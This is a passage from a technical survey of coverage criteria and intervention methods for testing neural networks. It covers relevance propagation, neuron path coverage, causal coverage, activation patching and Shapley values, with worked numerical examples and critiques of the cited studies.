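However, the rescaling can misrepresent a contribution's direction and size. If the contributions are −1, −0.1 and 1, the −0.1 becomes 0.45 and may count as active, although it lowers the receiving neuron's value. The −1 becomes 0 and can't count as active, although its effect is as large as that of the 1. At a threshold of zero, every non-zero contribution except the lowest is active wherever the receiving neuron is active. That helps explain why 5,000 images covered 98.5% of VGG-19's connections.

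Zhou and colleagues then generated tests for connections that the existing images had missed. The share of these tests that were adversarial examples averaged 62.6% and ranged from 11.4% on LeNet-4 to 99.9% on VGG-19. Tests aimed at single neurons produced no adversarial examples, but they activated only 18 neurons across all five networks.

For connections into the last layer, the high share follows from the definition. A connection there is active only if its output neuron has the highest score, so the test must make the network choose that class. If the starting image belongs to another class, a test that covers the connection must change the network's answer. Zhou and colleagues chose their VGG-19 targets from the deepest few layers and attribute the high share there to this depth.

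### Passing relevance back from the output

DeepCon compares contributions only within one step. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's answers, carries the comparison through the whole network. It starts with the score of the chosen class and divides this score among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer. If *R* is relevance, the basic rule is

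$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{v_i\,w_{ij}}{\sum_h v_h\,w_{hj}}\,R_j$$

In DeepCon's example, the output neuron's score of 0.76 splits into relevances of 0.2, 0.26 and 0.3. Suppose the neuron with relevance 0.26 receives contributions of 0.3 and −0.1 from the layer before. These add up to 0.2, so their shares are 150% and −50%. Multiplying the shares by 0.26 gives relevances of 0.39 and −0.13. A negative relevance means that the neuron counted against the chosen class. When contributions nearly cancel, the shares become very large, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.

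In a ReLU network without biases, a neuron's relevance equals its output times the rate at which the final score changes with that output. This is how much the score would fall if the neuron's output became zero and no later neuron switched on or off. Relevance therefore estimates one neuron's influence without a test that isolates it, but the estimate can be wrong when later neurons do switch.

### Combining only the important neurons

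*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) uses relevance to choose which neurons to combine. The method adds up each neuron's relevance over the training data and keeps the *m* highest-ranked neurons in one layer, usually the last hidden layer. For each of these neurons, a clustering algorithm sorts its training outputs into a few groups of similar values. The test targets are all combinations of one group per neuron, and each test input covers the combination closest to the outputs it produces in these neurons.

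Six neurons with two to four groups each gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve gave between 4,096 and 69,984. All 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5 would give at least 2⁸⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁵. DeepCT covers small combinations drawn from all the neurons in a layer, whereas importance-driven coverage includes every combination of groups for a few neurons.

Gerasimou and colleagues checked the selection by altering the most relevant pixels and measuring how far the neurons' outputs moved. On LeNet-5, the outputs of the selected neurons moved by 4.18 on average and those of randomly chosen neurons by 0.93. But relevance partly measures the size of a neuron's output, and large outputs have further to move. They also used the same method to choose the pixels and the neurons.

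They also added noisy copies of the test images to see whether coverage responds to meaningful changes. With six neurons on LeNet-5, noise in relevant pixels raised coverage from 47.0% to 52.1%, and noise in random pixels raised it to 51.1%. Noise in relevant pixels gave higher coverage on every network, but in this case the difference was only one percentage point, and the standard deviation between runs was almost three.

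The choice of layer affects coverage far more. With four neurons on LeNet-4, the same test images covered 33.9% of the combinations in the first convolutional layer and 86.0% in the fully connected layer. Gerasimou and colleagues recommend the last hidden layer because its features are closest to the meaning of the image.

### Neuron path coverage

Xie and colleagues apply relevance to all layers, so the tester doesn't have to choose one. In neuron path coverage (NPC), a path is a set of neurons in each layer, not a chain of single neurons. They build a map of the network's usual paths from the training data:

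1. For each training image, calculate the relevance of every neuron to the predicted class.
2. In each layer, take neurons with positive relevance, starting with the highest, until their total exceeds a fraction α of the class score. These neurons form the image's critical decision path. In DeepCon's example with α = 0.7, the total must exceed 0.532, so the neurons with relevances of 0.3 and 0.26 are enough.
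3. Write each path as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every neuron on it. Within each predicted class, sort the lists into a few clusters.
4. Merge each cluster into one abstract path, keeping the neurons that appear in more than a fraction β of its members' paths.

The structural variant, SNPC, compares a new test's path with each abstract path of the class the network predicts. In each layer, it divides the number of neurons on both paths by the number on at least one. This gives a similarity between 0 and 1, a range that Xie and colleagues split into 200 equal buckets. Coverage is the share of buckets the tests reach, counted separately for each abstract path and layer.

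The activation variant, ANPC, also uses the neurons' output values. For each cluster, it finds the training image whose path is most similar to the test image's path. It then measures the distance between the two images' outputs, using only the neurons on the abstract path, and sorts these distances into buckets.

The number of targets no longer depends on the width of the layers. Ten classes with four clusters each, three layers and 200 buckets give 24,000 targets. Each test can reach at most 12, one for each cluster of its class in each layer, so full coverage takes at least 2,000 tests.

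Many of the buckets may be impossible to reach. In a layer of ten neurons, the similarity is a fraction with a denominator of at most ten, so tests can reach at most 32 of the 200 buckets. Two tests with quite different paths can also fall into the same bucket if they are equally similar to the abstract path, and the second test then does not increase coverage.

### Masking the path

Xie and colleagues tested whether the paths matter by masking neurons, which means setting them to zero. For each training image, they first masked all the neurons on its path and then, separately, all the others. The table shows how often this changed the network's answer, at the α they chose for each network. SADL-1 and SADL-2 are small convolutional networks.

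| Network and data | Neurons on the path | Answers changed, path masked | Answers changed, rest masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| SADL-2, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

The last column is striking because the rest includes most of the network. But the rest also includes every neuron with negative relevance, and masking those neurons removes evidence against the chosen class. The experiment shows that the path is enough to produce the answer, but not that the other neurons had no influence on it.

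In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues split each path into fifths by relevance and masked one fifth at a time. On SADL-2, masking the five fifths changed 9.1%, 7.7%, 3.3%, 2.4% and 0.6% of the answers. These add up to 23%, so for at least 77% of the images, masking any single fifth left the answer unchanged, although masking the whole path changed every answer. Testing one neuron at a time would miss such joint effects.

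The clusters were less convincing on larger images. On SADL-1, the average similarity between two paths rose from 0.628 within a class to 0.708 within a cluster, but on ImageNet it barely changed, from 0.549 to 0.546. Clustering should raise the similarity somewhat in any case, because the algorithm groups similar paths together.

### What the coverage scores respond to

Xie and colleagues next replaced between 1% and 10% of a set of 1,000 correctly classified images with misclassified or adversarial ones. Both variants of NPC generally rose with the number of errors, and more steadily than the other criteria. But the paper rescales the curves for each criterion, so they don't show how large the increases were.

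They also compared coverage with how evenly a suite's predictions are spread over the classes. For suites of 500 tests, the average correlation was 0.871 for SNPC and 0.227 for importance-driven coverage. SNPC has a built-in advantage here, since a test can reach only the buckets of its predicted class. If a network with ten classes predicts the same class for every test, SNPC can't exceed 10%.

The averages that Xie and colleagues report for ANPC are wrong. The paper gives 0.601 for suites of 100 tests and 0.893 for suites of 500, but its results for the four networks average about 0.30 and 0.49. With suites of 100 tests, ANPC therefore did no better than importance-driven coverage, which averaged 0.298.

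Calculating SNPC for 1,000 images took 91 seconds on the CIFAR-10 version of VGG16, compared with about 3 seconds for importance-driven coverage. Neither figure includes the one-off analysis of the training data.

### What the tester gives up by selecting neurons

The table compares the criteria on hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons. Importance-driven coverage uses six neurons with two groups each, and SNPC has ten classes with four clusters each.

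| Criterion | Targets | Targets reached by one test |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 96,256 | 0 |
| Top-1 patterns | 131,072 | 1 |
| States of three-neuron paths | 1,048,576 | 131,072 |
| Contributions | 4,096 | varies |
| Importance-driven coverage | 64 | 1 |
| SNPC | 24,000 | up to 12 |

Selecting neurons keeps the number of targets manageable, but the score then depends on the selection method. Another way of assigning relevance could pick other neurons and give the same test suite a different score. Gerasimou and colleagues leave alternatives such as DeepLift for future work. Until somebody compares these methods, a tester can't tell how much of a score comes from the tests and how much from the attribution method.

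Another weakness of importance-driven coverage is that it ranks neurons by their relevance on the training data. It would leave out a neuron that rarely matters there but determines the output on unusual inputs, where testers most expect errors. NPC is less prone to this problem because it calculates a new path for every test.

Relevance propagation also needs its own rules for pooling, normalisation and other kinds of layer. Xie and colleagues say it doesn't support networks that predict a number instead of a class, although Gerasimou and colleagues had already used it on one that predicts steering angles. The attention layers of a transformer, the design behind most language models, are harder to handle because they multiply values that all depend on the input, so the rule has no fixed weight to use.

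Ren and colleagues left NPC and importance-driven coverage out of their 2026 study of language models because they consider relevance propagation often impractical for testing and limited to classification models. The second reason is weaker than the first, since four of their six tasks were classification. A model that writes text also gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and a tester could trace relevance back from the score of the chosen token. But the tester would have to repeat the calculation for every token and decide how to combine the resulting paths.

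## Inferring one neuron's effect from test data: causal coverage

Relevance propagation estimates a neuron's influence one input at a time. Causal coverage (CC) infers influence from the whole test suite by checking which neurons vary together after some adjustment for the other neurons in the layer. Ji, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *CC*, arguing that earlier criteria don't capture how one neuron influences the neurons after it.

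CC treats the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and an edge runs from each neuron to every neuron it feeds in the next layer. The tester records the neurons' outputs on the test suite and tries to recover the edges from these records alone. If *E* is the set of edges in the network and *Ê* the set of recovered edges, coverage is

$$\frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|E|}$$

If the tester recovers 1,024 of the 4,096 edges between hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, the suite scores 25%. The tester already knows *E* from the network's design, so the score is meant to measure the tests. In his doctoral thesis, *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Ji describes it as a measure of how well a suite exercises the inferred causal relations among neurons.

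### Confounding among neurons

Neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so their outputs tend to rise and fall together. If a condition neuron's output correlates with a decision neuron's, another neuron in the condition neuron's layer may be what actually affects the decision neuron, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Correlation can be misleading even in Sun and colleagues' small network, where A₁ computes 4x₁ + x₂ and A₃ computes −x₁ + x₂. For the inputs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), both neurons output 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has a weight of 1 from A₃ and 0 from A₁. It also outputs 1, 2 and 3, so it correlates perfectly with A₁ even though A₁ has no effect on it.

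The remedy is to compare tests in which A₃ has the same output. The input (1, 2) gives A₁ an output of 6 and A₃ an output of 1. The later neuron outputs 1, as it did for (0, 1), where A₁ had an output of 1. In statistical terms, the later neuron is independent of A₁ conditional on A₃.

### Conditioning on the other neurons

Standard causal discovery applies this idea without knowing the graph in advance. It keeps an edge between two variables only if no subset of the other variables makes them independent. In the 64-32-64 network, each pair of hidden neurons leaves 158 others, which have 2¹⁵⁸ subsets (about 4 × 10⁴⁷), far too many to test.

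In a plain feedforward network, only the condition neuron's layer feeds the decision neuron, so a tester who knows the network's structure needs to condition only once, on all the other neurons in that layer. This is the statistical version of holding their outputs fixed. But where those outputs leave the condition neuron only one possible value, as they can in the last hidden layer of the 67-22-63 digit classifier, the tester can't infer from the data any effect of changing it.

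Even when the condition neuron can still vary, two tests rarely agree on all 63 other outputs, so the tester has to generalise from tests that agree only roughly. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this can't work without further assumptions. If a statistical test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever continuous distribution the data come from, it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

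The reason is that for every dependent distribution, there is a conditionally independent one that produces practically the same samples. A third variable could, for instance, carry the common cause in its tenth decimal place, where no test of limited size would find it. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) calls these cases blind spots. It also shows that a valid test with some power is easy to build if the tester knows how the average of each of the two variables depends on the conditioning variables. With a neural network, the tester has only part of this knowledge. The weights specify how the decision neuron responds to the layer before it, but how the condition neuron varies given its neighbours depends on the images.

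Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, considers a weaker guarantee, under which a test's false-positive rate only has to settle at the promised level as the data grow, separately for each distribution. Any such test still has almost no power against some dependent distributions. But Sutherland constructs one that does better than chance against every dependent distribution, and whose probability of detecting any dependence above a chosen strength approaches 1 as the data grow. A tester could in principle use such a test to count only the stronger edges, although no fixed number of inputs would be enough for every network.

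### CC's shortcut

CC avoids conditional tests. In Ren and colleagues' description of the procedure for a single edge, *x* is the condition neuron's output, *y* is the decision neuron's output, and *v₁* to *vₖ* are the outputs of the confounders, the other neurons that feed the decision neuron.

1. Calculate the covariance of each confounder with *x* over the test suite. Covariance measures how far two values move together: it is positive if they rise together and negative if one falls as the other rises.
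2. Divide each confounder's covariance, ignoring its sign, by the total for all the confounders:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{|\text{cov}(v_i, x)|}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} |\text{cov}(v_j, x)|}$$

3. Multiply each confounder's output by 1 − αᵢ. Leave *x* as it is.
4. Recompute the decision neuron from these values for every test. Call the result *y′*.
5. Test whether *x* and *y′* are independent. If they aren't, count the edge as recovered.

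Suppose there are two confounders, with covariances of 0.6 and 0.2. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so step 3 multiplies *v₁* by 0.25 and *v₂* by 0.75. If one test gives *x* = 1, *v₁* = 2 and *v₂* = 4, and all weights are 1 with no bias, then *y* is 7 and *y′* is 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5.

The impossibility result of Shah and Peters doesn't apply to step 5, because testing for plain independence is much easier. The tester can shuffle the values of *y′* among the tests many times and check whether the real pairing shows a stronger relationship than the shuffled ones. But step 5 tests whether *x* and *y′* vary together, and finding that they do is evidence of an effect only if steps 2 to 4 have removed the confounding.

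### How much confounding remains

They don't remove it in the example. As long as the decision neuron stays on, the covariance between *x* and *y* splits into one part for *x* itself and one for each confounder:

$$\text{cov}(x, y) = w_x\,\text{var}(x) + \sum_i w_i\,\text{cov}(x, v_i)$$

Here var(*x*) is the variance of *x*, and the *w*s are the weights into the decision neuron. With weights of 1, the two confounders add 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. After step 3 they add 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. So even if the weight from *x* is zero, *x* and *y′* have a covariance of 0.3, and with enough tests CC will infer an edge where *x* has no influence.

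The leftover can also hide a real effect. If *x* has a variance of 1 and a weight of −0.3, its own part is −0.3, which the leftover cancels, so the total is zero. A test based on covariance would then miss the edge. If the outputs were normally distributed, any other test would miss it too, because zero covariance would mean independence.

Wider layers make the problem worse. The shares αᵢ always add up to 1, so each confounder shrinks less when there are more of them. The table is for the case where all confounders have the same covariance with *x*.

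| Confounders | Each output multiplied by | Confounding removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 63 | 0.984 | 1.6% |
| 4,095 | 0.9998 | 0.02% |

The shortcut works better when a few neurons account for most of the covariance. If the weights are equal and the covariances have the same sign, the proportion it removes is the sum of the squares of the neurons' shares of the covariance, which is 62.5% in the example with 0.6 and 0.2. But in a layer of thousands of neurons that all respond to the same image, *y′* will usually be almost the same as *y*, so step 5 amounts to an ordinary correlation test.

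Shrinking the outputs can also produce values that the network never computes. Suppose *x* ranges from 0 to 4, *v₁* and *v₂* both range from 8 to 12, all weights are 1, and the bias is −16. The decision neuron's pre-activation is then never below zero, so any increase in *x* raises its output by the same amount. After step 3, *v₁* is at most 3 and *v₂* at most 9, so the pre-activation is at most 4 + 3 + 9 − 16 = 0, and ReLU makes every value of *y′* zero. Because a constant is independent of every variable, CC misses an edge that was active in practically every test. Shrinking each confounder towards its average rather than zero would make this less likely.

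### What a recovered edge means

Since CC already recomputes the decision neuron from altered values, the tester could just as well give each confounder one constant value in all the tests. This would be an intervention, and it would remove the confounding completely. The decision neuron's pre-activation would then be

$$w_x\,x + \text{constant}$$

The test data add very little at that point. *x* and *y′* are dependent if the weight is nonzero, *x* varies across tests, and the decision neuron is on in some of them. The tester can check the first condition from the weights and the other two from each neuron's range. A perfect version of CC would therefore be hardly more demanding than criteria for single neurons.

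CC can recover many edges from a single photograph. If a ReLU network has no biases and the suite consists of twenty copies of the photograph at different brightness levels, every neuron's output is proportional to the brightness, and so is *y′*. Any condition neuron that is on therefore correlates perfectly with any recomputed decision neuron that is on, and CC recovers the edge between them. If half the neurons in each layer are on, CC recovers about a quarter of all the edges, including any zero-weight edges between neurons that are on. SS coverage of the same suite is 0%, because no neuron switches on or off.

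Real test suites vary in more ways than this, which makes weak edges harder to detect. Suppose *n* neurons in a layer vary independently and by the same amount, and have weights of equal size. Each neuron's correlation with the decision neuron's pre-activation is then 1/√*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting that correlation at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 500 tests if the layer has 64 neurons and about 32,000 if it has 4,096. A missing edge may therefore mean only that the suite is too small. *Causal Test Adequacy* (Foster, Wild and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same difficulty with causal tests and proposes treating the data as sufficient once the estimate has settled.

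The score also rises when a tester merely repeats tests. A correlation of 0.1 over 100 tests isn't statistically significant (p = 0.32). If the tester copies every test ten times, the correlation stays at 0.1 but p falls to 0.0015, and CC recovers the edge. Near-duplicates have much the same effect, and tools that generate tests by altering a few seed images produce thousands of them. Independence tests assume that each input is drawn independently, which isn't true of such a suite.

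Some edges appear by pure chance. At the 5% level, a test reports a relationship for about one in twenty pairs that have none, which could mean up to 840,000 false edges between two layers of 4,096 neurons. A stricter level reduces this number but misses more real edges. (Ren and colleagues got CC scores below 4% on language models, less than chance alone would give at the 5% level if no pair were related, so their test was presumably stricter.)

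An edge can also disappear after CC has recovered it. Adding inputs changes the covariances, so a barely significant relationship may stop being significant, and the score may fall even though the suite has only grown. The tester could keep every edge once CC has recovered it, but repeating the test after each new input creates another opportunity to recover an edge by chance. With enough repeats, CC would recover nearly every edge.

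### Cost

Ren and colleagues put the cost of CC at roughly

$$|S|\,m + |S| \sum_{i=1}^{w} \frac{n_i(n_i+1)}{2} + e + K m$$

where |S| is the number of tests, *m* the number of neurons, *nᵢ* the number in layer *i*, *w* the number of layers examined, *e* the number of edges and *K* a setting of the independence test. The sum is for the covariances. With 10,000 tests and two layers of 4,096 neurons, it comes to about 168 billion steps.

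This seems to leave out most of the computation. The shares αᵢ differ for each condition neuron, so step 4 must compute a separate *y′* for every edge and every test, and each *y′* is a sum over the whole earlier layer. For the same two layers, that takes 687 trillion steps, 4,096 times as many. The number of steps is still polynomial, but it grows with the cube of the width. In the 64-32-64 network, step 4 takes only about 2 billion steps for 10,000 tests.

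Testers save time by examining only part of the network. Ren and colleagues used three layers, citing Ji and colleagues' finding that three are enough for effective coverage. This leaves out more than 90% of the 32-layer Llama model they tested, and the score does not measure the edges in the omitted part.

### The experiments on image classifiers

Ji and colleagues evaluated CC with varied real-world inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training, often by adding a small mark to some images and giving them all the same false label. The trained network then works normally except on images that contain the mark. According to Ren and colleagues, the networks were LeNet, VGG and ResNet image classifiers. Ji's published code, *DL_CC*, runs on CIFAR-10 by default and includes a picture of the coverage pattern that backdoor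 inputs produce on that dataset.

Ji and colleagues report that CC outperformed earlier criteria in various settings with moderate overhead. That may well be true even if the causal interpretation is wrong. Adversarial and backdoor inputs can push neurons outside their usual range, and a neuron that moves further is easier to correlate with the next layer, whether or not it is the cause. Comparing CC with a score that uses no causal inference would better show whether the independence tests add anything. One such score is the share of edges for which the weight times the spread of the condition neuron's output exceeds some threshold.

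Inferred relations can also be checked against the network itself. *Neuron Dependency Graphs* (2022) extracts approximate rules of the form "if this neuron is on, that one is on" from the training data, and finds that they generalise well to the test data. Such a rule can hold even when neither neuron influences the other. In Sun and colleagues' small network with non-negative inputs, A₁ is on whenever A₃ is, although they are in the same layer and unconnected. *Neuron Dependency Graphs* therefore also compares the extracted graph with the network under interventions, and reports that the two respond in the same way.

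## Setting a neuron's value directly: ablation, patching and Shapley values

CC recomputes neurons from altered values as part of a statistical analysis. A tester who can alter values inside a network can also measure one neuron's influence directly, by running an input, overwriting that neuron's output and letting the later layers compute from the new value. The other neurons in the layer keep their original outputs, so the tester avoids the equations that often make it impossible to change one neuron alone by changing the input.

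Most research on such interventions comes from people who study the inner workings of trained networks, especially language models. They often intervene on components larger than a neuron. A layer of a language model usually has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a block of ordinary neurons.

### Choosing the replacement value

The tester can replace a neuron's output with zero (zero ablation), with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or with its value on another input (activation patching). Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of patching neuron *n* as

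$$I(n) = L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

Here *L* is a score computed from the network's output, *x* is the original input and *n*(*x′*) is the neuron's value on the other input.

The meaning of a result depends on the value that replaces the original. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If zeroing a component spoils the answer, the component might handle English, locations or this particular landmark. Patching in the component's value from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the rest of the task the same, so an effect suggests that the component deals with the landmark. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares patching with zero ablation of the same components and reports a large gap between the two effects in all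 five cases.

Some researchers object that replacing activations with zeros or averages pushes a model too far from any state it could really be in. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this argument in favour of patching. The objection to zeros is weaker for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative.

### One run per neuron and input

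Each intervention takes one extra run of the network, starting from the altered layer, so testing 100,000 neurons on 1,000 inputs takes 100 million partial runs. But each run shows the effect on every later neuron. For two layers of 4,096 neurons, 4,096 runs per input cover all 16.8 million pairs, whereas the search for SS coverage needs at least one linear program for each pair it targets. The tester hardly needs the runs for adjacent layers, because the direct effect on a pre-activation is the weight times the change in the earlier neuron's value. The runs are more useful for measuring effects on layers further on, where many paths combine.

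The count is much larger in language models because each neuron computes a separate value for each token. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion such values for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. At a hundred runs a second, patching each one would take about ten months, and the results would apply only to that prompt or similar ones.

### Estimating every effect from three passes

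Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It multiplies the change in a neuron's value by the rate at which the score responds to that neuron:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Two forward passes give the neuron values for *x* and *x′*, and one backward pass gives the rate of response for all neurons at once. A thousand pairs of inputs therefore take 3,000 passes, however many neurons the network has.

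The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, so it can be very inaccurate when the change would switch a later neuron on or off. For example, without its third input, neuron B₁ in Sun and colleagues' small network outputs ReLU(2*a* − 7*b*). At *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0, it outputs 0.8. Raising *b* to 2 switches it off, which changes its output by −0.8, but the estimated change is −7 × 2 = −14.

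The estimate can also miss a real effect. At *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.1 the neuron is off and its rate of response is zero, so the estimated effect of raising *a* to 0.4 is zero, but the output actually rises to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in attention, where the weights level off near 0 and 1, and others where two effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers. If the estimate of the second effect is −1 instead of −0.9, the total appears to be zero. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and repeats the backward pass with one layer blocked at a time. They then actually patch the highest-ranked components.

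Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five most influential components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The error came mainly from the response of later layers, and the curve of a neuron's own activation function predicted it poorly.

Their remedy adds a second term for the curvature of the score. On one GPT-2 task, this cut the error from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when they split the change into five steps. On factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B, even five steps only reduced the error from 53% to 49%. The correction also takes one forward pass and two backward passes for each component, while patching that component exactly takes one forward pass. Exact patching therefore looks like the better choice for a component whose estimate is already known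 to be unreliable. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a few components exactly and uses the errors found there to adjust the estimates for the others.

### When two neurons share an effect

Even exact interventions can mislead if they change only one neuron at a time. Suppose *a* falls from 0.4 to 0 while *b* rises from 0 to 2, as A₁ and A₂ do in the SS coverage example. The table gives the output ReLU(2*a* − 7*b*) for each combination.

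| | *b* = 0 | *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| *a* = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either change alone takes the output from 0.8 to 0. Adding the two single effects gives −1.6, twice the real change. If the tester makes the changes one after the other, the first accounts for the whole drop, whichever it is. If the tester instead starts with both changes made, restoring only *a* or only *b* does nothing, so neither seems to matter.

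Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. The neuron here acts like an AND gate because it stays on only if both inputs keep their original values. We can therefore find both causes by spoiling one input at a time, but not by restoring one at a time, which reveals neither. For an OR gate, which needs only one good input, the results are reversed.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes intervening in both directions, by spoiling inputs and by restoring them. That works for these two gates but not for every combination. Suppose a neuron needs any two of its three inputs. Spoiling one leaves two, which is enough, and restoring one when all three are spoiled leaves the neuron one short. Changing one input at a time therefore reveals no cause in either direction.

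### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among the players. To apply it here, let *N* be the set of *n* neurons that changed, and let *V*(*S*) be the output when only the neurons in *S* take their new values. Neuron *i* then receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

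This is the average change that neuron *i* causes when the tester changes the neurons in random order. In the example, *a* causes a change of −0.8 if the tester changes it first and 0 if second, so its Shapley value is −0.4. The same holds for *b*, and the two values add up to the actual change of −0.8 from changing both.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) explains that only Shapley values divide the total score among neurons so that a neuron that never makes a difference gets zero, interchangeable neurons get equal shares, and, when two scores are added, each neuron's share of the sum equals the sum of its shares of the two scores.

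The split is equal even though *a* lowers the pre-activation by 0.8 and *b* lowers it by 14, because the output can't fall below zero and so most of *b*'s reduction doesn't affect it. To see which neuron has the larger effect before this cutoff, a tester can look at the pre-activation instead.

Shapley values also don't show how the neurons combine. If *a* and *b* were backups for each other, so that the output fell to zero only when both changed, each would again receive −0.4. They would receive the same values if each change independently lowered the output by 0.4. To distinguish these cases, the tester has to compare the joint effect, which is −0.8 in all three cases, with the sum of the single effects, which is −1.6 for the AND gate, 0 for the backups and −0.8 for independent neurons.

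*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, makes this comparison for pairs of attention heads and finds a group of heads that can substitute for one another. Doing this for 100,000 neurons would require testing about 5 billion pairs, with a separate run for each pair on each input.

Exact Shapley values are even harder to compute, because the formula uses every subset of the neurons. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, which is manageable for a small network, but the 160 hidden neurons of the 64-32-64 digit classifier have about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

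### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

Ghorbani and Zou avoided the full sum by sampling random orders. They treated each filter in a convolutional network, which produces one feature map, as a single player, and used the network's accuracy as the score. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its average over a set of validation images. For each random order, they removed the filters one by one and recorded how much the accuracy dropped after each removal.

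Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, has 17,216 such filters, so a single complete order would take 17,216 measurements of accuracy. Two shortcuts reduce the work:

- Once accuracy falls below a threshold, they stop and count the remaining removals as having no effect. This saves nearly a factor of ten.
- They keep a confidence interval for each filter's value and continue sampling only the filters that might or might not belong in the top 100. This saves about another factor of ten.

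On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter. With the confidence intervals, most filters needed fewer than 10,000, and the ranking was almost the same (rank correlation 0.988).

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference, but random filters are an easy comparison. Comparing against a ranking based on removing one filter at a time would better test whether the combinations matter.

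Instead of accuracy, a tester could use the output of one decision neuron as the score and divide the change in that output among the neurons of the previous layer. But each Shapley value is an average over many artificial states of the network, so it doesn't identify a particular test in which one neuron affected another.

### Compensation by the rest of the network

Backups also occur in trained models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much the score of the most likely next token fell. They compared this drop with the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer adds to the score without going through later layers.

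The researchers expected the total loss to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also disturb the layers that depend on it. It was usually smaller. Another attention layer often contributed more after the removal, and some later blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses compensated for about 70% of the loss. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

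Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they removed single attention heads in several families of models. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a helpful head sometimes raised the score.

Part of the cause, possibly 30%, is a rescaling step. Before computing its final scores, a language model divides its internal values by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head tends to reduce that size, which scales up the remaining values. Suppose a token has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head scales up the rest by 2%, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its behaviour.

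Layers also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer just added, and undoes more when the previous layer adds more. Removing a component can therefore also remove the correction that would have followed it.

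A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant. The intervention correctly measures the effect of changing that neuron alone, but the neuron may still contribute much to the output in an ordinary run.

### Attribution graphs and the smallest circuit

Some researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a given behaviour, instead of scoring neurons one by one. One common tool is an attribution graph. The method freezes each nonlinear step at its behaviour on one prompt (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). This makes the model linear around that prompt, so each node's pre-activation is the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes. In *ADAG* (2026), the nodes are individual neurons, and the method keeps those whose contribution to the output exceeds a threshold.

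*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one backward pass per prompt to rank the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". Keeping about 200 neurons and setting the others to their averages left the model's preference for the correct verb form almost unchanged. Checking the circuit by intervention matters because the frozen graph can't show what would happen if a neuron switched on or off. In the earlier example, at *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0, the graph gives *b* a contribution of −7 × 0 = 0, although raising *b* would switch the neuron off.

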